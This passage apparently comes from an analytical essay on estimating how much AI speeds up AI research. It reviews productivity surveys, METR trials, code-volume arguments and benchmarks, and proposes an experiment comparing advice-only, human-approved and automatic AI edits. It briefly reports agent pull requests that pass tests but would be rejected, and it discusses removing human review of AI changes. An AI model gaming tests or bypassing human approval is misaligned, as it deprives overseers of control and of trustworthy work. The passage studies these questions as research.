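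Cotra estimates by how much AI must raise researchers' productivity for overall AI progress to double. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If researchers and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, the productivity uplift has to be the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the uplift today may have to be around 10.

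In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli's argument would greatly change Cotra's answer. If research computing grew in step with the uplift, an uplift of just 2 to 3 could make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The same doubling of progress could therefore mean that AI makes researchers three times as productive or ten times, depending on how much research computing has grown, which outsiders don't know.

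### Why people overestimate their own uplift

The best-known estimate of uplift inside an AI company comes from Anthropic's March survey, where the median answer was about 4x. Taken literally, this means AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

When people estimate how much AI raises their productivity, they are probably thinking of their speed rather than the value of their work. A survey METR (2026) published in May asked about the two separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

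Suppose a researcher works as usual from Monday to Thursday, then uses AI on Friday to build five small tools that would each have taken a day by hand. The researcher has done nine days' work in five, an uplift of 1.8 times. But without AI, the researcher would have built only the most useful tool. If each of the other four is worth a tenth as much, AI has raised the week's value from 5 ordinary days' work to 5.4, or by 8%.

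Respondents in METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. Such estimates are difficult because it is hard to remember how long work took before AI, or to imagine doing it without AI now. METR tentatively doubts that the effect is as large as respondents reported, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates. The rise may be more reliable than the levels, since someone who is consistently too optimistic will overestimate the effect in both years.

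METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February report and recommended a larger sample, a different framing and finer answer options. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code instead of self-reports. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$.

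The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. Data from Demirer and colleagues suggest a much smaller effect. They found that 17.3 times as much code went with 1.3 times as many releases, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.09. At that weight, eight times as much code would raise output by only about 20%. This doesn't refute Kwa, because the data measure releases rather than research, but it shows that the result depends more on the weight than on the eightfold rise.

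### Trials that developers don't want to join

A controlled trial can avoid both problems by allowing AI on some real tasks and forbidding it on others. METR ran one between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. For roughly the same months, respondents to a later METR survey remembered a 1.3-times increase in value. The groups and questions differed, but the contrast is a good reason to treat the remembered figure with caution.

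The 20% slowdown is a poor guide to how the agents of late 2026 affect productivity. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, the researchers had concluded that its data were an unreliable measure of current productivity, because developers who didn't want to work without AI were increasingly refusing to take part.

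Refusals like these probably lower the measured uplift. If five of ten developers work twice as fast with AI and the other five work only 10% faster, the average uplift is 1.55, but the trial would measure 1.1 if the first five refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

Timing the work has also become harder. A developer might run three agents on three tasks, finish them all in two hours, and record two hours for each task. The trial would then count six hours of work in a two-hour period. Becker and colleagues say their time measurements are unreliable for people who use several agents at once.

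The best experimental method, comparing work done with and without AI, stopped producing usable results around the time AI seems to have become much more useful. New trials will probably have to compare different ways of using AI, because too few people will agree to work without it.

### Signs of acceleration outside the companies

Faster research should eventually produce more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries in three areas and looked for changes in the rate of discovery. By August, people were finding software security flaws at a sharply higher rate. Mathematical results had sped up somewhat, though METR found this harder to measure objectively. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration.

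Optimisations are the most relevant of the three to self-improvement, because a faster algorithm can make AI cheaper to train or run. The lack of a clear rise in optimisations is therefore some evidence against a large general effect. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which have good reasons to keep their best optimisations secret. METR says it is quite plausible that they are making undisclosed discoveries.

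Sales figures can also mislead, because the growth of total revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the data cover. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

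Benchmarks can overstate or understate progress. Models already solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index may miss part of an acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

However, a benchmark can count work that nobody would use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' pull requests that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If this share stays the same as models improve, it affects estimates of the models' usefulness more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

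### A comparison of advice and applied edits

None of these studies isolates the effect of letting AI apply its own changes. METR's estimate covers everything Anthropic's staff do with AI, from asking a question in a chat window to leaving an agent to run experiments overnight. The surveys and trials compare work with AI to work without it. The published results are therefore consistent with Anthropic losing most of its acceleration, or hardly any of it, if AI could only give advice.

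The closest evidence is the rise in Anthropic's code output once Claude could run code, but the models were improving at the same time.

A company could separate the effects by assigning research projects at random to three groups:

| Group | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Advice | Read the code, logs and results, and write out changes for a person to apply and test |
| Approved edits | Also edit files and run tests in a sandbox, with a person approving each merge |
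| Automatic edits | Also merge and deploy changes that pass automated checks, without a person's approval |

Every group would need the same model, the same number of tokens and the same chips for experiments. The AI in the advice group would need to read as much of the codebase as the AI in the other groups, or the study would partly measure the value of that access. Server permissions would have to enforce the limits, or someone in the advice group would soon write a script that applies the AI's suggestions automatically.

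Comparing the advice group with the approved-edits group would show what the AI gains from editing and testing by itself. Comparing approved with automatic edits would show what the company gains or loses by removing human approval. A fourth group could let the AI run experiments but discard its edits, since much of the benefit may come from seeing results rather than making changes.

Each project would need its own copy of the code, so that one group couldn't benefit from another's discoveries. Whole projects should also be assigned at random, to stop developers from choosing the group they prefer. Developers would probably accept this design more readily than METR's trials, because everyone would still have AI.

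Researchers should measure how much less computing each project needs to train a model to a fixed score on hidden tests, rather than count lines of code or merged changes. They should also record the hours people spend, and subtract the time and computing used to fix faults from any savings.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the monthly results of similar projects vary with a standard deviation of half their average, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two groups. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

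$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{0.5}{0.2}\right)^2 = 100$$

project-months, such as 20 projects for five months. Successive months on the same project aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Starting each project with a month under the same rules would help, because the researchers could then allow for differences that were there from the beginning.

To test for compounding, the company would also have to let each group's AI improve the scaffolding it uses for later research. The researchers could then time a series of equally large improvements. Suppose the advice group takes 30, 33 and 36 days for the first three. If the automatic group takes 20, 22 and 24 days, applying edits automatically has made research 1.5 times as fast, but each step still takes longer than the last. If it takes 20, 18 and 16 days, its growth is speeding up while the advice group's is slowing down.

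A company in a race is unlikely to limit AI to giving advice on a third of its projects for several months. It could run an easier experiment on agents that already do research on their own, making half of them wait, say, eight hours before each edit takes effect. This would measure how much the delay slows research, but not how much a human reviewer's judgement adds or how many harmful changes the reviewer would have stopped.
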